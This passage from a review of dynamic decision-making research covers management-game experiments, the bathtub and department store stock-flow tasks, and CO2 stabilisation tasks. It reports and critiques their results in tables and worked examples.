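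The same oversight explains why many players had a second boom. After a long glut, one player had let capacity fall to 570 units while the consumer-goods firms ordered 500. The player sensibly ordered 60 units to replace worn-out machines, but this raised total demand to 560 just as capacity fell to 510. The resulting shortage started the cycle again.

### Separating delay from feedback

The investment game combines delays, reinforcing loops and a supply line, so it can't show how much each contributes. Ernst Diehl, a researcher in Sterman's group at MIT, varied two of these features separately. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks* (Diehl, 1989), players tried to keep an inventory at its target for 30 rounds by adjusting production, while sales drifted at random. Missing the target and changing production both added to their costs. Production also affected sales, and Diehl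 made this effect positive, negative or absent, weak or strong, and immediate or delayed by two or four rounds. He told the players which version they faced.

The table gives the average score in each version. A player's score is the lowest possible cost divided by their cost, so 1 is perfect play.

| Effect of production on sales | No delay | Two rounds' delay | Four rounds' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
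| Strongly negative (−0.6) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Weakly negative (−0.3) | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.70 | | |
| Weakly positive (+0.3) | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Strongly positive (+0.6) | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

A strong side effect in either direction lowered the average score from 0.70 to just under 0.5. Delay made almost no difference. The versions with a side effect had average scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.53 for delays of zero, two and four rounds.

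The 1989 result for delay is weak evidence because only nine people finished the experiment. It also tested a particular kind of delay, in which extra production reached the inventory immediately and only its effect on sales came late, whereas beer-game players have to wait for the goods themselves. Diehl and Sterman's *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995) found that both delays and stronger feedback made performance worse. Most other inventory experiments have found the same, so the 1989 result for delay is an exception.

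Players may know about these features and still fail to handle them. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002), people explained their reasons as they managed a simulated system. They knew what made the task complex but could not cope with it well, with either of the two feedback formats. "Misperception" may be the wrong word for some of these errors, since a player can notice a delay and still struggle to work out what to do about it.

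### Boom and bust in a new market

Sales of a new product often surge and then collapse. Atari's video game sales grew from $35 million in 1976 to more than $2 billion in 1983, the year it lost $539 million. Paich and Sterman (1992), in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, turned this pattern into a game for 122 MIT students, mostly MBA students, many with several years of business experience.

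Each student ran a firm that launched a product, and set its price and target capacity every quarter for ten simulated years. Capacity took about a year on average to reach its target, whether the student was expanding or cutting it. A computer-run rival launched a similar product at the same time and followed simple rules.

Two feedback loops drive the market. People who have just bought the product tell others about it, so sales lead to more sales. But each sale also shrinks the pool of people who have not bought yet. Sales are the flow into the stock of owners, and they peak when that pool runs low, even though the number of owners is still rising. After that, the firms can sell only to the few remaining newcomers and to owners replacing worn-out units. The faster sales grow, the sooner and more steeply they fall, so a firm that cuts prices and expands quickly brings the fall closer.

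One student's log from his first attempt shows how difficult this is to manage. He planned to grow at the market's pace but soon fell far behind his orders. He raised his target to 500,000 units and then to 1,000,000, with a note to "vow never to add again". He kept raising it until it reached 5 million units a quarter, although orders never passed about 2.7 million. Capacity peaked just as orders hit bottom, and by quarter 21 he had lost $475 million.

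Paich and Sterman compared the students with a simple rule that sets capacity as follows:

$$C^*_t = 0.5\; D_{t-1}\,(1+g_{t-1})^{2.88}\left(\frac{B_t}{C_t}\right)^{0.83}$$

$D$ is the industry's sales, $g$ is the latest growth rate of those sales, $B$ is the firm's backlog of orders and $C$ is its current capacity. The rule targets half the market, projects recent growth forward, and adds capacity when the backlog is too large. It sets the price 25% above the unit cost. The rule makes no allowance for the market saturating, yet it earned more than the student in 492 of 565 trials (87%).

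Paich and Sterman call this rule naive, but they chose its two exponents by searching for the values that earned the most across the markets in the experiment. The rule therefore benefits from some hindsight, as the beer game's benchmark does. Still, the large exponent on growth can be justified in advance, because someone who projected the current growth rate over the year that capacity takes to arrive would use an exponent of 4. The students' decisions implied an exponent close to zero, so they hardly allowed for growth.

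The experiment had five versions of the market, which differed in the strength of word of mouth and in how often owners replaced the product. Each student played every version once, in varying order. With weak word of mouth and frequent replacement, students earned $605 million on average and the rule earned $922 million. With strong word of mouth and rare replacement, the rule still made $229 million, while the students lost an average of $121 million. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that the loops themselves make people perform worse, since everything else about the game stayed the same.

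### What five attempts taught

The students improved with practice, but their decisions suggest that they learned something narrow. The weights in the table come from fitting a more general version of the rule above to each student's choices. A weight of 1 on current sales would mean that capacity changes in full proportion to sales.

| | First trial | Fifth trial | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
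| Profit as a share of the rule's profit | 13% | 63% | 100% |
| Share of students who beat the rule | under 4% | 17% | |
| Weight on current sales | 0.49 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Weight on growth in sales | −0.06 | 0.09 | 2.88 |
| Weight on backlog relative to capacity | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.83 |

By the fifth trial, students paid less attention to current sales and relied more on what they remembered from earlier trials. They had learned roughly how large the market would be after the boom, so they built that much capacity early and held it. One student explained that he couldn't beat the competitor during the peak and would prepare for the replacement market. This strategy works if the next market is about the same size as the last one, but a manager who launches a different product has no such figure to remember.

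Students also failed to learn to use prices to match demand with capacity. A firm that can't fill its orders can charge more, which raises profit and slows the boom, and a firm with idle factories can charge less. Students mostly lowered their prices as costs fell, and some matched a rival's price cuts while they had large backlogs of orders. Their pricing hardly changed over the five trials.

Paich and Sterman found no sign that experience helped students most in the markets with the strongest feedback loops, as it should have if it had taught them about the loops. Results varied so much from trial to trial that the study could have missed a modest effect, and no student faced the same market twice, so none could try a different plan under the same conditions. Like the beer-game players who improved over 20 games, the students gained most clearly from whatever stayed the same from one attempt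 to the next.

### Fish without a tragedy of the commons

The usual explanation for overfishing is the tragedy of the commons. A boat owner keeps all the money from an extra catch but shares the damage to the fish stock with everyone else, so each owner fishes too much even if all of them understand the consequences. Erling Moxnes, an economist in Bergen, tested whether people would still overfish a stock they did not share. *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (Moxnes, 1998) reports an experiment in which 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each managed a simulated, previously unfished stock as its only owner.

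Participants consistently bought too many boats. Overcapacity averaged 60%, and the fish stock ended on average 15% below its best level. A sole owner bears the whole cost of both mistakes, so selfishness towards other fishers cannot explain them.

A made-up example shows how an owner could get into this position. Suppose a stock of $S$ thousand tonnes grows by $0.4S(1 - S/1000)$ thousand tonnes each year. An untouched stock of 1,000 doesn't grow, because the sea is full, and growth peaks at 100 a year when the stock is 500. The largest catch that can continue indefinitely is therefore 100 a year. If the owner builds a fleet that catches 160, it makes its full catch for eleven years. Much of the early catch is fish that accumulated before the fleet existed, and the landings give no sign that this surplus will run out. In the twelfth year there are too few fish left for a full catch. An owner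 who counts the fish and stops the decline at 500 will save the stock, but must then leave more than a third of the fleet idle.

Moxnes's subjects built too many boats and then restricted their catch severely, so the damage to the fish stock was much smaller than the waste on excess boats. He notes that Norwegian and other real fisheries also combine too many boats with tough quotas. The commons problem could still matter at sea, since rivalry between owners could add to an error that each would make alone.

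These subjects matter because few experiments have used people who work with the kind of system they are asked to control. Their experience in the sector did not protect them as a group from error. However, working in fisheries gives little practice at this decision. Skippers know where to find fish and officials know how to administer quotas, but hardly anyone in either job has repeatedly chosen the size of a whole fleet for an untouched stock and watched the results over decades.

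A second experiment, reported in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* (Moxnes, 1996), began with the opposite situation. Subjects set the reindeer quota for a district where earlier herds had already eaten most of the lichen, and every subject allowed too much grazing. Lichen is a stock, with growth as its inflow and grazing as its outflow, so a herd that eats exactly what grows keeps the pasture depleted. The pasture recovers only if the herd eats less than the current growth, which may be small when little lichen is left. Moxnes attributes the errors to static thinking. Someone who imagines that each herd size goes with a fixed amount of lichen would expect a smaller herd to bring the lichen back, even if that herd still eats more than grows.

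### A town and a forest fire

Dörner and Brehmer studied messier systems than Sterman did. In Dörner's simulated town, the subject played the mayor, and a decision about housing or the local factory could affect many other things. Sterman reads Dörner's early work as showing that people tend to think in single chains of cause and effect, and so struggle when one action has several consequences. Because the mayor has many goals and no best policy can be calculated, it is harder to judge how badly a mayor has done than how badly a player running a beer factory has done.

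Brehmer's task has a clearer measure of success. The player acts as a fire chief, sending crews to fight a forest fire that keeps spreading while the player thinks. Players did worse when the crews' reports arrived late. Unlike a beer-game player, who can always see the current stock, a fire chief with late reports sees only where the fire was earlier. If the fire advances 50 metres a minute and reports are four minutes old, the chief will send crews to a point already 200 metres behind the real edge.

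*In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, a review of 33 experiments published between 1978 and 1997, suggests that such difficulties depend more on the task than on the type of person. In these experiments, measures of task complexity mostly had significant effects on performance, but no single measure of thinking or learning style explained the results.

### What a microworld leaves out

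Microworlds let researchers run tests over decades of simulated time that would be impossible in a real economy. Sterman could cut a single feedback loop and rerun the same decisions, and Paich and Sterman could double the strength of word of mouth while keeping the product, rival and costs the same. Case studies of real booms can't separate causes in this way.

The stakes in these experiments were much lower than in real life. Diehl's players could expect about $40 for four sessions, and Paich and Sterman's students earned bonus points towards a grade. The students' firms also could not go bankrupt. The student who wrote "Fire the CEO" stayed in charge and cut his losses to $268 million by the end, whereas a real company might have run out of money or replaced him first. In a real market, bankruptcy would remove some of the worst managers, but new firms might still repeat their mistakes.

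The players also lacked the people and institutions that surround a real decision. A fleet owner can ask a biologist, negotiate with a bank and argue with a board. These discussions might prevent some errors, or add new ones if everyone involved shares the same misconception. The investment game is also unrealistic in scale, because no real manager orders capital for an entire economy. Sterman's rerun without the feedback loop suggests that thousands of firms could create the same cycle even if each followed a rule that made sense for a firm of its size. The game can show that such a rule leads to instability, but not that any particular executive has misunderstood anything.

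In other respects the games are easier than real management. Players saw accurate figures immediately, whereas managers' data are often late and incomplete, and managers may change jobs before an investment pays off or fails. Sterman compares this with learning to drink alcohol. Beginners often take another drink before the last one has had its effect, but they feel the consequences within hours and most learn to slow down. A firm that builds too many factories may not feel the consequences for years, and by then it may be hard to tell which decision caused them.

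## The bathtub and department store tasks

A player who builds too many factories in a management game may have misjudged a delay, overlooked a feedback loop, or failed to work out how the stock would change. To test only whether people can work out how a stock changes, researchers gave them short pencil-and-paper problems with one stock, one inflow and one outflow, and no delays or decisions.

### Drawing the water in a bathtub

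Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, gave students at MIT's management school a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to draw the amount of water in the tub on a blank graph. The tub starts with 100 litres, and 50 litres drain out in every period. For some students, the same numbers described money entering and leaving a firm's bank account.

The inflow followed one of two patterns. In the *square wave*, 75 litres flowed in during each of the first four periods and 25 during each of the next four, and this cycle then repeated. The water rose by 25 litres a period to 200 and then fell back to 100.

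In the *sawtooth*, the inflow falls steadily from 100 litres a period to zero over four periods, then climbs back to 100 over the next four. The water rises for the first two periods because the inflow is above the outflow of 50. The net flow falls from 50 to zero in that time, averaging 25 litres a period, which adds 50 litres. The tub is therefore fullest after period 2, at 150 litres, although the tap ran fastest at the start. It is back to 100 litres after period 4, when the tap is off, and reaches its lowest level, 50 litres, after period 6.

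Linda Booth Sweeney, then at Harvard's school of education, scored the drawings feature by feature:

| What the drawing had to show | Square wave | Sawtooth |
|---|---|---|
| No sudden jumps in the water level | 89% | 99% |
| Peaks and troughs at the right times | 86% | 40% |
| Water rising when more flows in than out, and falling when less does | 80% | under 50% |
| The right slope | 78% | 28% |
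| The right amount gained or lost in each stretch | 63% | 37% |
| Average over all features | 77% | 48% |

The most common mistake on the sawtooth was fairly mild. Students worked out the right amount of water at each turning point but joined the points with straight lines instead of curves. They lost marks for the slope but had understood most of the problem. Students who drew the water falling while more flowed in than out made a more basic error. One student with a doctorate in physics wrote correct equations linking the stock to its flows, then drew a curve unrelated to them.

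The shape of the inflow may not fully explain the gap between the two versions. One class did the square wave version two weeks into a system dynamics course, and a different class did the sawtooth version on its first day. Neither class had yet studied stocks and flows.

Later authors often quote a single result from this study, that only 36% of the students answered correctly, but that figure is for the sawtooth task. Sterman (2002), in *All models are wrong*, reproduces the sawtooth bathtub and gives 36% as the share of MIT graduate students who got it right, even with generous marking. Cronin and Gonzalez repeat the number without mentioning that students did much better on the square wave. The 36% is lower than the 48% in the table because it counts only students with correct answers, whereas the 48% includes partial credit for each feature.

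Booth Sweeney and Sterman's third task added a delay and a feedback loop. A factory holds 50,000 widgets in stock, and its weekly orders jump from 10,000 to 11,000. Production takes four weeks to respond, so the stock drops by 4,000. The factory must then make more than 11,000 a week for a while to rebuild the stock, for example 12,000 a week for four weeks. Only 44% of the students drew production rising above orders. Most drew it climbing to 11,000 and staying there, which would leave the stock permanently 4,000 short.

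### When is the store fullest?

Students might fail these tasks because they can't draw graphs or do the arithmetic. Sterman therefore designed the department store task, adapting an idea from the researcher Günther Ossimitz. Subjects use the 30-minute graph to answer four questions about when the most people entered, when the most left, when the store was fullest and when it was emptiest. They can also tick a box for "can't be determined". The first two questions require only reading the graph, while the last two require understanding the stock.

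Cronin and colleagues gave the task to 173 graduate students at the start of a systems course at MIT. All had studied calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Almost all could read the graph, with 96% and 95% right on the first two questions. But only 44% knew when the store was fullest and 31% when it was emptiest. (Sterman's 2002 paper gives 94%, 94%, 42% and 30% for 172 MIT students. These are probably results from the same students, so they shouldn't count as a separate confirmation.)

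The store is fullest at minute 13, when the entering and leaving curves cross. The most common wrong answer, given by 29% of the students, was minute 8, when the number of people entering exceeded the number leaving by the most. The store is emptiest at minute 30, but 30% chose minute 17, when the net outflow was greatest. Only 3.5% thought the store was fullest when the most people were entering. Most of the students who erred had therefore noticed that people were also leaving, but thought the store was fullest when the number of people inside was growing fastest.

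Another 17% said nobody could tell when the store was fullest, and 25% said the same about when it was emptiest. Students may have thought they needed to know how many people were inside at the start. The errors about the emptiest minute probably didn't come from trouble comparing the two areas on the graph, since 12 support staff at MIT all picked the larger area correctly when asked.

### The twelve-minute version

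Cronin and colleagues then ran five experiments to find out why people did so badly. In the first, 271 students from a later year of the same course got a shorter version, with 12 minutes of data and no more than 15 people entering or leaving in any minute. The last column below is the running total of the net flow.

| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Net flow | Change in the number inside since the start |
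|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | +6 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +7 |
| 4 | 14 | 12 | +2 | +9 |
| 5 | 9 | 8 | +1 | +10 |
| 6 | 9 | 7 | +2 | +12 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | +12 |
| 8 | 7 | 9 | −2 | +10 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | −9 | +1 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | −4 | −3 |
| 11 | 10 | 15 | −5 | −8 |
| 12 | 8 | 12 | −4 | −12 |

The store is fullest at minutes 6 and 7, with 12 more people than at the start, and emptiest at minute 12, with 12 fewer. Someone who expects the stock to follow the same pattern as its net flow would choose minute 2 as the fullest and minute 9 as the emptiest. But the store has only 6 more people than at the start at minute 2, and it still has one more at minute 9.

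To test whether line graphs were causing the errors, the researchers gave each student the data as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or text. The table shows the share who answered the stock questions correctly, with the original 30-minute task for comparison.

| Format | Students | Fullest | Emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute line graph | 173 | 44% | 31% |
| 12-minute line graph | 63 | 52% | 41% |
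| 12-minute bar graph | 64 | 69% | 55% |
| 12-minute table | 78 | 54% | 45% |
| 12-minute text | 59 | 47% | 42% |

Students who got a table or text did no better on the stock questions than students who got a graph, so trouble with graphs can't be the main explanation. Cronin and colleagues also conclude that the simpler version did not help, but their evidence for this is less convincing. It comes from the two line graphs, where the improvement of eight to ten points could be chance. Students with the bar graph did much better than those with the original task, and the 25-point gap on the question of which minute the store was fullest would rarely arise by chance. Bars may represent people entering and leaving one by one better than a continuous line does. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two classes took the task in different years. Nearly a third of the students with the bar graph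 still failed, although it covered only twelve minutes and used small numbers.

### Familiar settings, effort and feedback

In the second experiment, the researchers changed the story behind the 30-minute graph. They told each of 47 Carnegie Mellon University undergraduates that it showed people in a store, water in a bathtub or the speeds of two cars, where the stock is the distance between the cars. Only 28% correctly identified when the stock was largest, and 26% when it was smallest. Students given the car version did best at finding when the stock was largest, with 38% correct compared with 22% for the store version, but the difference could be due to chance.

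The groups had only 13 to 18 people each, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. By the usual statistical standard, 10 of the 16 people with the car story, or 63%, would have had to answer correctly to count as better than the store group. Better evidence comes from Cronin and Gonzalez, who tested 81 students with either the store or a more familiar example, a checking account. The account made no reliable difference. Telling some students that researchers would inspect their answers and compare them with those from other highly ranked universities didn't help either.

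The third experiment offered a more direct incentive. Sixty-nine undergraduates at George Mason University took part for course credit, and 32 of them could leave as soon as they had answered all four questions correctly. Otherwise they had to stay for an hour. These students handed in their answers, learned which ones were wrong, and tried again. On the first attempt, 16% of the 32 found the minute when the most people were in the store, and 13% found the minute when the fewest were. Both figures were slightly lower than for the 37 students without this incentive.

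Students in the incentive group reacted badly to being told they were wrong, and many could not believe it. Only 4 of the 27 who had missed the minute when the store was fullest got it right on the second attempt. Cronin and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors were more than carelessness. They also write that the rate of improvement did not increase across attempts, but by their own figures 9 of the remaining 23 succeeded on the third, a higher share than on the second. By the seventh attempt, 81% had found the fullest minute and 84% the emptiest, and nobody improved after that.

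Some of those who eventually succeeded may have learned how the stock behaves, while others may have tried one prominent point on the graph after another until they reached the crossing. The researchers would have had to give everyone a new graph afterwards to tell the two apart. The clearest evidence that the difficulty can persist is the six students who never found the minute when the stock was highest, despite having an hour and a reason to leave.

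### Adding up five people a minute

People might understand accumulation but not realise that the store problem requires it, so in the fourth experiment 37 George Mason students did a warm-up first. In the warm-up, ten people enter an empty store each minute and five leave, and the student writes down how many are inside in each of five minutes. The correct answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen students got it wrong, and most of them wrote the net flow, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5.

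The students then answered the usual four questions about a different five-minute graph:

| | Fullest | Emptiest |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier students, no warm-up | 8% | 16% |
| All students with the warm-up | 27% | 38% |
| Those who got the warm-up right | 53% | 68% |
| Those who got it wrong | 0% | 6% |

The warm-up may have helped a little, but the evidence is borderline and the students without it came from another semester. The contrast among students who did the warm-up is much stronger. About half of those who passed it found the fullest minute, and none of those who failed it did.

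Cronin and colleagues conclude that about half the students lacked the concept of accumulation. This conclusion may be too strong, because a student could have read "how many people are in the store each minute" as asking for the change in that minute, and some researchers blame the format of such tasks for many of the errors. The errors of students who passed the warm-up are harder to explain this way. These students had just added up a stock correctly, but almost half of them could not find when the next one was largest.

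### Who took the tests

All five experiments used students. The baseline, the format experiment and the last experiment, described below, used MIT students. The Carnegie Mellon students got $5 whatever they wrote. The only reward for a correct answer in any of the experiments was the chance to leave early.

Scores also varied widely between groups of students. In the baseline, 44% of the MIT students correctly identified the minute when the store was fullest, compared with 28% at Carnegie Mellon and 19% of the George Mason students who had no incentive. These groups differed in age and training, and the George Mason students had a different graph. Still, the spread is about as large as any effect of format or warm-up, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for adults in general. People with less mathematical training than MIT graduate students may do worse, but the experiments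 didn't test that.

Many later results also come from classrooms. *Findings From Four Years of Bathtub Dynamics at Higher Management Education Institutions* (Kapmeier, 2004) describes how system dynamics teachers around the world began using the bathtub tasks to challenge students before teaching them the subject. This makes it easy to collect many samples, but most of them consist of people enrolled in a course.

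### Copying the shape of a flow

The earlier experiments asked only when the stock was largest and smallest, so they couldn't show how people thought it changed in between. In the fifth experiment, Cronin and colleagues had 282 MIT students draw the number of people in a store over 30 minutes. Each student saw a graph of one of eight pairs of flows, with no numbers on the vertical axis. A drawing passed if it rose and fell at the right times and curved the right way.

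| Flows | Correct path for the number in the store | Drew it correctly | Share of wrong drawings that copied a flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both constant, more leaving | Falls in a straight line | 83% | 33% |
| Both falling, constant gap | Changes in a straight line | 78% | 56% |
| Inflow rises to meet a constant outflow | Falls, more and more slowly | 58% | 69% |
| Inflow rises above a constant outflow | Rises faster and faster | 44% | 89% |
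| Inflow falls to meet a constant outflow | Rises, more and more slowly | 56% | 80% |
| Inflow rises to meet the outflow, then drops back | Falls, levels off, falls again | 31% | 56% |
| Inflow rises above the outflow, then returns to it | Rises in an S-curve | 53% | 57% |
| Inflow rises above the outflow in an S-curve | Rises faster and faster, then steadily | 19% | 89% |

Overall, 54% of the drawings were correct. Of the incorrect ones, 71% had the shape of the inflow or the net flow. Cronin and colleagues attribute these drawings to the correlation heuristic, which would also explain why so many people picked minute 8 in the original task.

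The 71% probably overstates how often people copied a flow. The flows in the third, fourth and fifth rows are straight lines, so a student who knows that the store is filling up, but doesn't think about how fast, might draw a straight rising line and appear to copy the inflow. In the fifth row, the researchers counted rising straight lines as upside-down copies of a falling flow. Without these, the share drops to about 65%.

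Other drawings are hard to explain except by copying. In the last row, 89% of the wrong drawings reproduced the S-curve of the inflow, a shape unlikely to come from carelessness. In the third row, 44% of the wrong drawings showed the store filling up while more people left than entered, which is impossible, even though the students had the right information on the page.

How often people use the heuristic also depends on how the data are presented. In the 12-minute task, 44% of those who got the fullest minute wrong with a line graph chose the minute with the greatest net inflow. The share was 16% with the bar graph, 6% with the text and 3% with the table, where the student has to subtract to find the largest difference. People with a table or text failed about as often as people with a line graph, but they mostly made other mistakes. In every format, about half of the wrong answers were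 "can't be determined". The heuristic therefore seems to be something many people use when a graph has an obvious peak, rather than the reason they don't understand the stock.

### When the heuristic gives the right answer

One reason the heuristic may seem sensible is that it works when the net flow grows exponentially. Suppose the net flow starts at $N_0$ and grows at a constant rate $g$, so that $N(t) = N_0 e^{gt}$. Adding it up from time 0 to time $T$ gives the stock:

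$$S(T) = S_0 + \int_0^T N_0 e^{gt}\,dt = \left(S_0 - \frac{N_0}{g}\right) + \frac{1}{g}\,N(T)$$

The part in brackets never changes, so the stock is a constant plus a fixed multiple of the net flow, and the two curves have the same shape.

Only exponential growth has this property. To see why, suppose that the stock always equals a constant plus $b$ times the net flow, with $b$ positive. The net flow is the rate at which the stock changes, so

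$$N = \frac{dS}{dt} = b\,\frac{dN}{dt}$$

The net flow must therefore change at a rate proportional to its size, so $N(t) = N_0 e^{t/b}$. If $b$ is positive, the net flow grows exponentially at the rate $1/b$. If $b$ is negative, a positive net flow decays exponentially while the stock rises towards a ceiling, so the stock's curve looks like the flow's turned upside down.

For example, suppose a debt stands at 400 and the yearly deficit is 20, growing at 5% a year. After 14 years, both have roughly doubled, to about 800 and 40, so the assumption that the debt follows the deficit has held. If the government then holds the deficit at 40, the debt keeps rising by 40 a year and reaches about 1,360 after another 14 years, although the heuristic predicts that it will level off.

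People can draw the same false reassurance from real figures. Cronin and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.80 between the United States' yearly federal deficit and its national debt from 1950 to 2005. The correlation is high because both grew strongly. Someone who had seen only those two series could reasonably conclude that cutting the deficit would cut the debt. Greenhouse gas emissions have also grown strongly, so past experience can similarly mislead people about the carbon dioxide in the air.

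## The CO2 tasks

The carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air is a stock. Burning fuel and clearing forests add to it, while plants and oceans remove some. Around 2000, surveys showed that most Americans believed global warming was real, yet many wanted more evidence of harm before paying to prevent it. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2002), in *Cloudy skies*, suspected that much of this complacency came from the kinds of error people make in the bathtub tasks, and they wrote new tasks about the climate to test this.

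### The climate stabilization task

Subjects first read a short description of the climate, adapted from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They learn that natural processes remove about half as much CO2 as people emit. A graph then shows the concentration of CO2 rising a little further and levelling off by 2100. Subjects have to work out what emissions would produce that curve, and either draw them or choose from a list.

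Where the curve is flat, the net flow is zero, so emissions must equal removals. Emissions start at about twice removals, so emissions have to fall by about half.

Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing how and knowing when*, used a version with convenient numbers. In it, people emit 36 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, nature removes 18 billion, and atmospheric CO2 levels off in 2050 at about 10% above its 2015 level. The atmosphere held roughly 3,130 billion tonnes in 2015, so a 10% rise adds about 313 billion. If removals stay at 18 billion and emissions fall in a straight line to match them by 2050, the gap averages 9 billion tonnes a year over 35 years, which adds 315 billion. The table compares this path with three others, in which emissions change steadily until 2050 and then stay constant.

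| Emissions by 2050 | CO2 added each year after 2050 (billion tonnes) | CO2 in 2050, compared with 2015 | CO2 in 2100, compared with 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise by 10% | 21.6 | +22% | +57% |
| Stay the same | 18 | +20% | +49% |
| Fall by 10% | 14.4 | +18% | +41% |
| Fall by half | 0 | +10% | +10% |

Removals would not really stay constant, because plants and oceans take up more CO2 when there is more of it in the air. The first three rows therefore exaggerate the rise, although CO2 would still be climbing in 2100 in all of them. In the task, the concentration rises too little for this extra uptake to make a wrong answer right. Even if removals grew by 8% along with the concentration, emissions would have to fall by 46%. Once the concentration is steady, the oceans and plants gradually come into balance with it and absorb less each year, so emissions have to keep falling too. In the answer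 that Sterner and colleagues marked as correct, emissions fall to the level of removals and the two then decline together.

### What MIT students answered

Sterman and Booth Sweeney gave the 2002 version, which was multiple choice, to 171 students on the first day of MIT's introductory system dynamics course. In the scenario for 85 of them, CO2 rose from 370 parts per million (ppm) to 400 and levelled off. For the other 86, it fell to 340 ppm and levelled off, which requires emissions to drop below removals at once and later rise to equal them. The correct answers are in bold.

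| What emissions would have to do | CO2 rises to 400 ppm | CO2 falls to 340 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep rising until 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Rise by about 8%, then level off | 21% | 0% |
| Rise by less than 8%, then level off | 20% | 2% |
| Stay at the current rate | 14% | 7% |
| Fall gradually by about 8%, then level off | 7% | 23% |
| Fall gradually by more than 8%, then level off | **18%** | 22% |
| Drop at once by more than 8%, then level off | 14% | **44%** |

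The 18% who answered correctly is barely more than the 14% expected from random guessing among seven options. Students did much better in the version where CO2 fell, but they may not have understood it better. Someone who assumes that emissions follow the same path as the concentration would also choose falling emissions, and 45% chose a gradual fall, which would leave CO2 rising for years.

The answer options make the 18% figure imprecise. The scoring counted the 14% who chose an immediate large drop as wrong, although they had noticed that emissions must fall a lot. It also gave full marks to anyone who thought a 10% cut would be enough. The clearest result is that 47% thought emissions could rise, which would require natural removals to more than double. One of these students correctly wrote that removals would stay at about the same level, then concluded that emissions would climb until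 2100.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, replaced the list with a blank graph and gave it to 212 MIT graduate students. Each student first drew future removals and then the emissions needed to stabilise CO2 at 400 ppm. A student who expected forests to absorb far more CO2 could draw higher emissions and still be right, as long as the two lines were consistent with the concentration curve. But 84% drew lines that violated conservation of mass. Nearly two-thirds thought CO2 could level off while emissions stayed above removals. About three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and most of the others had studied economics.

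The 84% figure comes from this 2007 experiment, although Sterman has repeated it elsewhere. It is easy to confuse with the 2002 results, in which 82% of the students chose a wrong option when CO2 rose and 56% did when it fell.

### If emissions stopped overnight

In another task in *Cloudy skies*, students imagined that human emissions dropped to zero in 2000 and drew what would happen over the next 50 years. Sterman and Booth Sweeney compared the drawings with a climate model in which CO2 starts to fall at once but takes until 2050 to return to its 1990 level. Of 97 MIT students, 22% drew CO2 peaking and then declining. The most common mistake, which 31% made, was to draw CO2 levelling off in 2000 and never falling.

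Students may have made this mistake because they forgot about natural removals, which the task description did not mention, and not because they misunderstood accumulation. If nothing removed CO2, they would be right that its level stays constant once emissions stop, like the water in a plugged tub with the tap off.

The temperature drawings are even harder to interpret. In the model, temperature rises for about three more decades and then falls slowly, and 36% of 186 MIT students drew something like this. But most climate scientists now expect temperature to stay roughly level once CO2 emissions reach zero, because the cooling from falling CO2 about offsets the further warming as the oceans slowly respond. So the 18% of students who drew temperature levelling off were probably closer to the truth than they were given credit for.

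### Knowing the rule without using it

Subjects in the department store task have no prior opinions about the store, but most people have opinions about climate change. A wrong answer to a CO2 task could come from an error about accumulation, missing knowledge of the carbon cycle, or a view about what will or should happen.

Sterner and colleagues tried to separate these causes. Their 214 participants came from 49 countries and were taking a free online sustainability course run by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They chose between four graphs of emissions and removals, or "I don't know", and were then randomly split into three groups. One group answered a direct question about how emissions and removals must relate for CO2 to stabilise. Another answered the same question about water in a bathtub, and the third only read an explanation that used the bathtub as an analogy. All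 of them then repeated the original task without having learned whether any of their answers were right.

| What participants did in between | Number | Correct on first attempt | Correct on direct question | Correct on second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about CO2 | 74 | 26% | 54% | 24% |
| Direct question about a bathtub | 77 | 17% | 70% | 29% |
| Read a bathtub explanation | 63 | 22% | | 30% |

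Sterner and colleagues conclude that most people understand accumulation and know how to apply it, but don't recognise when a problem requires it. The jump from 17% to 70% within one group supports this. But the direct questions were also easier because they included the right answer in words, and people may recognise a rule that they could not have produced themselves. Almost half of the group with the CO2 question still got it wrong. The results are consistent with many people knowing the rule but not thinking of it, and a large minority not knowing it, at least for CO2.

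More surprisingly, the direct questions hardly helped on the second attempt. Most people who had just picked "inflow should reduce to and stay equal to the outflow" went back to a graph in which the inflow did not do this. Only the bathtub question may have helped, and the evidence for that is weak.

The participants' explanations of their second answers suggest several reasons for this:

- 26% matched the shape of one graph to another, or said only that everything must stabilise. This is the correlation heuristic, and about 45% of participants chose the graph that fits it.
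- 17% wrote about population growth, deforestation or other things that they expected or wanted to happen, and did not treat the task as a question about two flows.
- 7.5% thought that a constant gap between emissions and removals would keep CO2 constant.
- 7.5% thought that emissions must fall below removals to make up for past emissions, although this would make CO2 decline.
- 23% correctly explained that emissions must equal removals.

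Most of the remaining answers were too short to classify. A task about a shop or a bathtub would probably not produce the second group. These people may have known enough about climate change to be distracted by it.

*A Bayesian latent mixture model approach to assessing performance in stock-flow reasoning* (Kary, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) pooled six studies with 202 psychology students at the University of New South Wales. In one version of the task, students used sliders to set emissions for each of ten decades so that CO2 would level off. A second version used the same curves to show spending, earnings and debt over ten weeks. A third used them for CO2 again but invited students to think of it as debt, with labels such as "CO2 absorption (earnings)".

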